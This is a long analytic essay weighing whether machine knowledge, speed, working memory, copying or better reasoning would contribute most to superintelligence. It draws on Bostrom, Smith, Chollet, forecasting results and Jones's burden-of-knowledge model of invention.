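# Knowledge, speed or memory, and which machine advantage would do most to produce superintelligence

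## What the question asks and how machines and brains compare

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities far exceed those of people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve the term for a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their proposed benchmark is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with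 the technology of 2010. Both definitions require broad superiority, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify.

Computers have long been better than people at storing facts and calculating quickly, but worse at reasoning about unfamiliar things. As their reasoning catches up, writers disagree about which ability matters most for superintelligence. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that roughly human-level reasoning combined with a computer's ordinary strengths is already superintelligence. Others think better reasoning and learning would contribute most, or doubt that the machine's strengths are much of an advantage when any person can use a laptop or join a team.

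### The abilities in question

A system's knowledge store is what it has learned and can recall. In a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word, this store consists of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and any documents the model can search. Working memory is the information a mind or model can hold and use at one time while solving a problem. A doctor may know thousands of diseases and still lose track of a patient's sixth symptom. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

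Serial speed is the number of steps of thought a system completes in a given time when each step needs the result of the last. Parallel computation means running many steps or many copies at once, with none needing another's result. A long proof needs serial speed if every line depends on the one before. Parallel computation suits tasks such as screening a million molecules against the same test, which a slow machine with enough processors will do well.

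Copying means running many identical instances of a trained system, so every instance has what the system learned. A firm that runs twenty copies of a model pays to train it only once, but it would have to train each of twenty engineers it hired.

Human-like reasoning covers drawing patterns from little data, judging what matters and learning unfamiliar tasks. It is the hardest of these abilities to measure, though the amount of language people need gives some idea of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects estimates that a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. A large language model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many, so people seem to get far more out of each word. But this comparison leaves out everything else that children take in. Xie and Alanwar also report a calculation by the AI researcher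 Yann LeCun that a child's eyes have delivered roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes by the age of four, fifty times as much data as the biggest collections of training text contain. How much of that visual data a child learns from is disputed.

### Bostrom's three forms and DeepMind's list

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

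Faster minds and more minds both mean more thinking per day, but *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, explains two limits that apply only to adding minds. A collective needs a task that it can break into parts, and its members must put effort into communicating. In the guide's example, one person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed finish only a little sooner than one. Groups do benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

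Bostrom also separates direct from indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at initially, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. If he is right, the choice between knowledge, speed and memory mainly affects what happens first and how quickly the rest follows.

Genewein and colleagues start from the hardware and list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The first two columns below give their list. The other two match it to the abilities defined above and to Bostrom's forms, though this matching is a matter of judgement.

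| Digital advantage | What it consists in | Ability concerned | Bostrom's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing data at high bandwidth | Knowledge store, through faster reading | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Faster sequential steps (depth) or more steps at once (breadth) | Serial speed; parallel computation | Speed for depth, collective for breadth |
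| Working memory capacity and memorisation | More information in use at once; recall of large parts of the internet | Working memory; knowledge store | Possibly quality |
| Substrate independence | Moving a system to a faster or more efficient computer | Serial speed, indirectly | Speed |
| Lossless replication | Copying the code together with the memory state | Copying | Collective |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Passing records or learning signals between instances | Copying; knowledge store | Collective |

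Working memory is the hardest advantage to place in Bostrom's scheme. In a book excerpt reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people can only work through by "plodding calculation". If so, greater capacity alone would produce what looks like better thinking, making memory hard to separate from quality.

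The table has no separate row for better reasoning. Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop after it reaches the level of a median human, so they take that much reasoning as given and list what more computing power adds to it. Their list therefore cannot show that these additions matter more than the reasoning.

### People and models in numbers

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of human speed, putting the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The paper's simplest example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word has about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist's rate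 is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Faster movement would not raise the figure much. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving. Rates for other activities in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 28 and 45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

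*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second. It excludes how hard a typist strikes a key and the computation in the brain behind each choice. Xie and Alanwar report that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but argue that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. Deliberate thought is the relevant part for a comparison with language models.

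The contrast between machines and people is clearest in reading. Xie and Alanwar cite a reading speed of about 238 words a minute for non-fiction, at which a person needs more than five and a half hours to read an 80,000-word book. Genewein and colleagues say that current models can ingest several books in seconds. If that means three such books in ten seconds, the model reads about 6,000 times faster than the person. The gap is smaller for writing, because a language model has to produce each word after the ones it depends on. A model that wrote 50 words a second (a round number for illustration) would produce 250 bits per second by the same calculation used for the typist, or 25 times the typist's rate.

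*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) cites the papers behind the two classic estimates of human working memory, George Miller's on the "magical number seven" (1956) and Nelson Cowan's on the "magical number 4" (2001). Bostrom uses the lower estimate and puts the limit at about four or five chunks. A context window that holds three books holds 240,000 words. Dividing words by chunks would be wrong because a chunk can be a single digit or a whole familiar pattern; chess masters, for example, recall positions in chunks that novices lack. Bostrom also warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. Text that fits in the window is available to the model, but only separate tests can show whether the model uses the right sentence at the right moment.

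Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit on how much knowledge a person could acquire. Someone who took in information at the rate of a champion memoriser, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain actually stores about one billion bits, or around an eighth of a gigabyte. The brain's connections could in principle hold some 50 terabytes, so on these figures slow intake limits human knowledge long before storage space does. Zheng and Meister concede that unconscious learning might bypass the limit, though they have found no convincing account of how.

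Humans have no equivalent of copying that could be measured. Even one person faced with two competing tasks delays the second until they have dealt with the first. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so "a deep mystery". Software has no such restriction, and Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows what any of them learned. He adds that the copies would need a shared format for memories. Genewein and colleagues raise another difficulty, that watching a record of another agent's decisions is not always enough to learn to make such decisions oneself.

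### Why firing rates and clock rates mislead

Bostrom writes that neurons fire at a peak of about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at some two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. At 200 firings a second, a half-second task leaves time for a chain of about 100 firings, so he argues that any mental act completed within a second takes at most roughly a hundred sequential steps, and possibly far fewer. Recognising a face must then depend on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. The argument for this limit on quick tasks is persuasive, but it does not show that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person.

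The ratio of clock rates doesn't show how much faster a machine thinks than a brain, because it leaves out how many cycles a useful step of thought takes. A clock cycle is a tiny operation, and a language model needs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes. Many of them run in parallel, but the model has to pass through its layers in order before it can begin the next word. If the ratio carried over to writing, a model would produce twenty million words a second, compared with a typist's two, and no model comes near that speed.

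*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends the comparison by allowing a thousand transistor operations in series for every neural spike, and still concludes that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. The page presents this figure as a lower bound on what physics permits. It leaves out the work a neuron does in deciding whether to fire, and does not claim to predict how many operations a simulated neuron would need. The argument is reasonable on those terms, but it concerns how fast future machines could think and gives little guidance about a model running today.

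In the brain, the speed of a component is a poor guide to the speed of the whole. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits per second, roughly the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, and nobody has explained the hundred-million-fold drop between sensory input and behaviour. It is safer to compare machines and brains by timing both on the same complete task and checking the quality of the results.

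### Changing one ability at a time

A direct way to find out what an ability contributes is to change it while holding the others fixed, then measure how much performance changes. Game organisers already do something similar. Zheng and Meister mention that programs may play people at the strategy game StarCraft only if their actions are limited to a rate that humans can sustain. Both sides then act at roughly the same speed, so the result depends on their other differences. Tests that compared two ways of managing one model's memory on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 come close to the same design.

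Speed is hard to isolate because its effect depends on whether the environment speeds up too. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), finds that if an agent and its environment speed up at the same rate, their interaction changes only in pace. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events and makes better decisions, which an observer might well call greater intelligence. Anyone comparing a faster system with a slower one therefore has to specify whether they get equal time or an equal number of steps. In equal time, the faster system may take more steps and give a better answer, but with equal steps it gives the same answer sooner.

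The comparison must also specify what tools and help the humans have. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their tools improve, so they limit the humans in their yardstick to 2010 technology. A model may look far superior to a person working from memory but only modestly superior to the same person with a search engine and a colleague. Both comparisons are legitimate ways to answer different questions.

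No single test will settle the question for every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence is the ability to reach many goals in many environments, and that any weighting that combines all of these into a single score is arbitrary. More working memory might greatly improve how well a machine checks a long contract but not how well it guesses a stranger's mood. A claim about superintelligence therefore needs evidence from each task separately, with gains across most of them.

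There is a further complication if the abilities multiply each other. Suppose that performance equals reasoning times speed, that both start at 1, and that reasoning rises to 3 and speed to 10:

- Speed first: 1 × 1 = 1, then 1 × 10 = 10, then 3 × 10 = 30. Speed adds 9 points and reasoning adds 20.
- Reasoning first: 1 × 1 = 1, then 3 × 1 = 3, then 3 × 10 = 30. Reasoning adds 2 points and speed adds 27.

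The start and finish are the same whichever order the abilities change in, but the one that changes last accounts for the larger gain. Measuring gains as ratios removes this effect here, because speed always multiplies the total by ten and reasoning always multiplies it by three. Ratios do not help when one ability is a bottleneck. If a problem does not fit into working memory, a tenfold increase in speed may bring no improvement before memory grows but a large improvement afterwards.

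Part of the disagreement may come from whether one starts with a computer or a person. Computers had speed and storage for decades before they could reason about unfamiliar problems, so reasoning seems to be what made the difference. A person who starts using a computer can already reason, so the gain comes from the machine's speed and memory.

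## The claim that human-level reasoning plus a computer is already superintelligence

Noah Smith's essay *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026, begins with what computers could do before they could reason. A century ago, he writes, most people would have counted quick calculation and a large memory as intelligence. Once machines had both, people kept the word for the abilities that machines still lacked. But computers were already contributing to research. In the 1970s, mathematicians needed a computer to check the very large number of cases in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour.

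Language models then supplied the missing part. Smith thinks they handle language, patterns and concepts about as well as people do, and he suggests their arrival may have been only the "last mile" to superhuman intelligence. A system that combines these abilities with a computer's older strengths can read a scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once and work on a proof without sleeping. No person can do these things, so Smith concludes that AI is already superintelligent, even if its scientific reasoning only matches that of a fairly smart human.

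Smith also suggests, more tentatively, that AI's biggest advantages over human brains may always come from recall, speed and working memory. Human judgement, he suggests, may already be close to the best that is mathematically possible, because evolution specialised people in drawing patterns from little data. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but, Smith supposes, would sound like any bright person if asked where to have lunch.

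The conclusion about today's AI doesn't depend on this ceiling. If judgement can improve a great deal, AI can gain another advantage while keeping those it has. But the claim that the biggest gains will *always* come from memory and speed requires the ceiling, and the evidence for it is thin. Smith observes that AI has improved greatly at mathematics and coding while chatbots don't seem much more intelligent in conversation. This could also be because developers can automatically check a proof or a program and train a model on the result, but have no such check for a lunch recommendation.

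Smith's examples also mix several advantages together. In one, researchers working with the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, and the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. It tested 6,000 combinations in each round. A human researcher might test 30 in a good month, and at that rate one round would take almost 17 years. Most of that gap comes from laboratory equipment running many reactions at once. The model chose what to try next, but the comparison doesn't show how much its choices contributed.

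### What Smith means by superintelligence

Smith uses "superintelligence" loosely. The term normally requires broad superiority over humans, and he accepts that AI is "jagged", much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A commenter at Noahpinion objected that people don't usually call a system generally intelligent or superintelligent if it is well below human level on many common-sense tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" is a better fit for a system that is superhuman in some areas but makes errors that few humans would make.

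Smith answers that human intelligence is jagged too. His rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can, yet nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent. This works against anyone who demands superiority at every task, but the usual definition requires superiority only across nearly all cognitive work, which people have over rabbits. Smith's claim is easier to defend if it means that AI's combination of abilities already exceeds any person's in some kinds of research, though he says it is not yet clear whether AI has sped up science overall.

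Smith may also overstate the machine's memory, which he calls "essentially infinite". Another of his readers described how a coding agent runs out of room during a long project and has to condense its record of the work, which loses details and leads to mistakes. Smith himself lists long-term memory among the things AI would still need before it could take control of the planet.

### Chollet's upper bound and the tools people already have

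François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, took a different view in social media posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes in a later essay at Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Alex Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that the ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A player who masters an unfamiliar game after ten rounds has a better ratio than one who needs a thousand. The ratio has a maximum because no learner can do better than the evidence allows. Chollet compares progress towards that maximum to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less than the one before.

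He grants that even smart people fall a little short of the maximum and that machines will be faster, with unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools such as notebooks, databases and calculators. If he is right, Smith has compared a machine with a person without those tools.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They also think speed seldom matters outside games such as chess, because most work doesn't require long chains of rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems and people keep overall control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that comparing AI with people who use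 AI almost guarantees the first conclusion, since every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. The objection is sound, because the comparison can show only what the person adds and not how capable the AI is.

Towell answers Chollet by pointing to the limits of working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only about seven of them at once, and some patterns disappear when a person looks at a few variables at a time. Suppose a lamp lights whenever an odd number of three switches is on. Someone who watches any two of the switches learns nothing about the lamp, because the third can always reverse the result. A search through 500 switches for three that work this way would have to cover 20,708,500 groups of three.

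But a person could write a program to run that search. Towell's main example raises the same difficulty. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded where decades of human effort had failed, and Towell attributes this to its ability to relate thousands of parts of a protein at once. But AlphaFold also learned from a large stock of structures that experimenters had already worked out, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of working memory. Biologists also use AlphaFold as a tool, so Chollet could cite it in support of his view, although it does far more of the thinking than a notebook does.

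Smith replies to Chollet that people who work together can use only the patterns that one of them can grasp and explain to another, whereas a machine can use a pattern without simplifying it for anyone. Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of human behaviour at 10 bits per second. At that rate, a pattern that takes one megabyte, or eight million bits, to specify would take more than nine days of continuous talking to pass on. Colleagues could send each other the file in a second and run it without understanding it, so Smith's reply is strongest for work in which somebody has to understand the pattern to build on it.

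### Copying, tacit knowledge and cloud laws

In the later essay, Smith accepts that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns but gives three reasons why AI could still raise productivity enormously. He says all three depend on a computer's ordinary strengths, not on better reasoning, though the strengths differ from reason to reason.

Copying is the simplest case. A company that wants more machine thinking can build another data centre, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. This requires parallel computation and a model good enough for the job, but not faster thought or a larger working memory. A reader at Noahpinion pointed out that firms don't keep adding other kinds of machinery indefinitely, because each addition earns less and equipment wears out. Smith agreed, and said he expects the number of machines per person to rise, as it did in earlier industrial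 growth. That would be a large economic change, but a million copies of an average engineer may still fail at a problem that no average engineer can solve.

Smith's second argument concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says that nobody, even inside Zeiss, knows exactly how the company makes them, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. There is no complete blueprint for a rival to steal, and hiring a few employees wouldn't give it the whole method.

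Smith imagines a factory in which workers wear cameras and sensor gloves while AI combines the recordings and proposes small changes to the process. The main advantage is the knowledge store, since one system could hold what hundreds of employees know separately. Speed would help it get through the recordings, but the factory still has to try each change. If it can run ten trials a week, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still gets only ten results, so better judgement about which trials to run would help more. Another difficulty, which the same reader raised, is that recordings show what workers do but not why. Smith acknowledges that the whole proposal is speculative.

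Smith's third argument is about what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that technology could exploit but that are too diffuse for a person to intuit or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation and made little progress. Language models now converse fluently, although nobody can fully explain how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air follow similar regularities, and whether AI could learn to control these systems without a textbook theory of them.

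He attributes this ability to working memory, but the language example fits the knowledge store better, because a model's command of grammar is in its trained parameters before it reads any of the user's text. The example also doesn't meet his definition, because human brains can clearly absorb the regularities of language. Children learn to speak even though people can't explain the rules to one another. Protein folding is a more convincing candidate, because people have no simple rule for it and no intuition that works.

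The reader who doubted the first two arguments also noted that engineers already control many systems they can't fully describe, using simple devices that measure an error and correct it. Smith replied by asking why such feedback rules had never produced natural language. That is a fair answer for language, but it doesn't show how many other useful regularities are too complicated for existing methods yet orderly enough to learn.

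### Irreducible error and the forecast about elections

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect a ceiling. They argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people already perform close to this limit.

The idea has a simple mathematical form. One common version of the Brier score takes the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares it. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the forecaster's expected score is

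(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Skill can reduce only the first term, at best to zero. When the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so nobody could beat the 60% forecast by more than 0.01 on average.

But the true chance in this formula depends on what the forecaster can know. If further reading divides the 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and one with a 45% chance, the best expected score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Wide reading can therefore lower an error that looked irreducible. But the error can't keep falling indefinitely, because in a chaotic system a tiny mistake in measuring the present soon becomes a large mistake about the future.

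In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. AI has caught up quickly since then. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

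Parity with human experts doesn't refute the prediction. If those experts are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, a good machine should catch up with them and then stop improving, so the test is whether AI keeps improving from here. One tournament win is weak evidence either way. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports experts' view that AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change in policy would affect crime.

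The American midterm elections of November 2026 were closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's example. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's human forecasters with a betting market on the day before the vote. Across 16 Senate races, with Alaska still undecided, the forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101. The comparison did not include AI forecasters, and no comparable AI score seems to have appeared in the days after the vote.

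The 2026 midterms suggest that some forecasting error was avoidable. G. Elliott Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that The Economist's forecast gave each party about an even chance of controlling the Senate, while another model gave the Democrats an 82% chance. The Democrats won, but a single result can't show which probability was better. Still, the forecasters had access to much the same polls, and two such different figures can't both have been the best available estimate.

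A small experiment by David B. Wheeler comes closer to separating knowledge from reasoning. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (2026), he told ten chatbots to read the polls and betting markets, and all ten correctly predicted a Democratic Senate. Without that material, six said the Republicans would keep it. Current information changed the answers, but the chatbots may just have repeated the favourite in the polls and markets, and their answers are not independent tests because they all concern the same election.

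How AI caught up matters for Smith's thesis. Telling the Future says that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that human forecasters often rely on judgement because they have no time to do the research. AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week, and for one question a system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. This is some of the best evidence for Smith, since wide reading and speed seem to make up for weaker judgement. But Telling the Future also reports that the models now reason through questions much better than they did a year earlier, so the improvement can't all come from reading more.

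### The case for better reasoning

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom bases his argument for quality superintelligence on a comparison with other animals. He notes that elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains, yet they don't build complex tools or reason abstractly as people do. More speed or greater numbers wouldn't fully make up the difference. If a modest change in how brains work gave people language and science, he argues, there may be other useful mental abilities that no human has. A machine with them could solve problems that faster or more numerous human-like minds would find practically out of reach.

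Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare modern people with their distant ancestors, who were biologically almost the same but could do vastly less because they had worse knowledge and tools. This comparison favours accumulated knowledge, whereas comparing people with animals makes reasoning seem decisive. The two are compatible if reasoning has to pass some threshold before knowledge can build up. Neither shows how much a machine would gain from reasoning far beyond that threshold.

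Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, expect machines to gain from speed and copying even before the quality of their thinking improves. They also argue that small intellectual advantages can have large effects, citing the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated other societies without having different brains. The example supports the claim that small advantages matter, but the conquistadors' advantages were in technology and planning, so it is weak evidence about better reasoning in particular.

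Yudkowsky's disagreement with Chollet goes back to at least 2017, when he answered an earlier Chollet essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. There he asks how a mind's power grows as it gets more resources and is improved further. More computing power helps very little with some problems, and a commenter at Noahpinion gave the example of planning and scheduling problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. If each added item doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Another commenter replied that computers routinely solve very large problems of this kind, because the cases that arise in practice are often easier than the worst ones. Programs solve them partly by using structure in the problem to skip most of the search, and finding that structure takes better reasoning.

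## The burden of knowledge in human invention and whether a machine would bear it

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to a field, and each discovery leaves the next generation a little more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Noah Smith writes at Noahpinion that AI "basically busts right through this wall", and a system that reads quickly and passes what it has learned to every copy does seem to escape the burden. But the burden is only one explanation of why discovery now takes more effort. Another is that the remaining ideas are harder for anyone to find, and if so, removing the burden won't help much.

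### How inventors choose what to learn

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that people can sell a machine but cannot transfer their education to someone else. Everyone begins life knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones points out that people must first climb onto those shoulders by learning what is already known.

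Inventors can respond by training longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing. They can also learn a narrower subject, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They also needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who did.

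In Jones's mathematical model, the knowledge behind each technology forms a circle. A future inventor chooses a technology, such as aircraft or drugs, then a place on its circle and how far round to learn. If *b* is the fraction of the circle that the inventor learns and *D* is the amount of knowledge in the whole circle, the education costs

(*b* × *D*)<sup>*e*</sup>

where *e* is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. A larger *b* brings more ideas, because someone who knows more facts and methods can combine them in more ways. Developing an idea takes knowledge from the entire circle, so the smallest possible team is 1/*b*, rounded up. An inventor who has learned half the circle needs one partner, and an inventor who has learned a fifth of it needs four.

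*D* grows as technology advances. Inventors also spend more on education, because ideas earn more in a larger and richer economy, but their knowledge still narrows if *D* grows fast enough. Suppose *e* is 1, spending on education rises by half and *D* doubles. An inventor who would have learned half the circle now learns three-eighths of it (0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and the smallest team that can cover the whole circle grows from two people to three.

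A less obvious result of the model is that inventors in fields with more to learn don't train for longer, but specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. Drugs may take more learning than toys, but people can choose which to work on. If drugs offered a worse return on the effort, fewer people would enter the field and those who did would face less competition, until expected lifetime incomes in the two fields were equal. Inventors in the model spend a fixed proportion of their income on education, so they spend the same amount in every field.

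### What the patent record shows

Jones's evidence comes mainly from 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35%, and teams grew in all 36 technology categories he examined.

Jones used inventors' age at their first patent to estimate how long they had trained. Patents don't give dates of birth, so he searched a website of public records and found matches for about 56,000 inventors. The patent records name inventors only from 1975 onwards, so an older person's first patent in the records might not be their first. To reduce this problem, Jones counted only people who first appeared after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

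He measured specialisation by how often an inventor's next patent fell in a different field. He looked only at people who worked alone, because a specialist who joins many teams can have patents in many fields. The chance of switching fields fell by about 6% per decade. It fell in 34 of the 36 categories, but the decline was statistically significant in only 20.

Jones also compared fields, estimating the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields with larger citation trees, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, with almost no difference between fields with large and small trees.

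These patterns fit the model well, but Jones built it to explain them, so the fit is not an independent test. The age data also cover only 7.5% of American inventors, mostly people who had not yet signed over their patent rights to an employer. Jones found that they differed little from other inventors after he allowed for this. His best argument is that training became longer while expertise became narrower. If people had simply decided to study more, their expertise should have become broader.

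Research on the most celebrated discoveries suggests a larger delay. *Age and Great Invention* finds that Nobel laureates and great inventors were about six years older when they made their breakthroughs at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. An ageing population, which a commenter on the LessWrong post *against the burden of knowledge* raised as a possible explanation, can't account for the whole change, because the paper separates out that effect and finds that innovators began producing major ideas eight years later. The teams behind scientific papers have also kept growing. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) estimates that they grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022, while the papers covered a narrower range of topics.

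### The release of Soviet mathematics

Larger teams could have other causes. Email and cheaper travel make collaboration easier, expensive equipment encourages people to share it, and laboratories may now list people as authors when they would once have thanked them in a footnote. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a case in which the amount to learn jumped suddenly while these other influences did not.

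Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and publication abroad and kept much of their work secret. Around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere gained access to decades of results. They gained more new knowledge in some subfields than in others, because Soviet researchers had been far ahead in partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat vary across space and time, but not in abstract harmonic analysis.

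The study covers papers in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010. Agrawal and colleagues classified subfields as Soviet-rich or Soviet-poor by the share of papers that Soviet researchers had published between 1984 and 1989, and excluded papers with Soviet authors. Email reached both groups, so comparing them should cancel out any general effect it had on collaboration.

In Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards (33%). In Soviet-poor subfields it rose from 1.26 to 1.55 (23%). The Soviet-rich subfields therefore had an extra increase of 8% (1.33/1.23 = 1.08), and a statistical analysis that allowed for other differences between the subfields gave the same figure. The gap did not begin to widen until shortly after 1990. Authors in Soviet-rich subfields also cited more Soviet work than before and became more specialised,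 as Jones's account predicts.

The main difficulty is that Soviet mathematicians emigrated as their research became available abroad. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with the immigrants' became less productive and often moved to lower-quality institutions. Mathematicians might therefore have formed teams because jobs and journal space had become scarcer. Agrawal and colleagues answer that the same pattern appears in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. The published version of their study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect outside the United States. These findings weaken the objection but don't remove it, because mathematicians compete for jobs internationally.

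This is good evidence that a larger stock of knowledge makes people specialise and work together. But the effect is modest, since teams also grew by 23% in the subfields where the Soviet contribution was small. The study also did not measure whether each mathematician produced fewer ideas as a result, which is the part of Jones's theory that matters most for a comparison with machines.

### Fishing out and the Bloom figures

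The rival explanation is that people find the easiest ideas first. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish in shallow water that bite readily are caught first, leaving the deeper and warier ones. On this account, even someone who knew everything in the field would find each new idea harder to reach than the last.

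Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors produced the best-known figures on declining research productivity. They divide the growth rate of a technology or an economy by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and it now takes 200, research productivity has halved. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, reports their finding that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. They estimate that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years.

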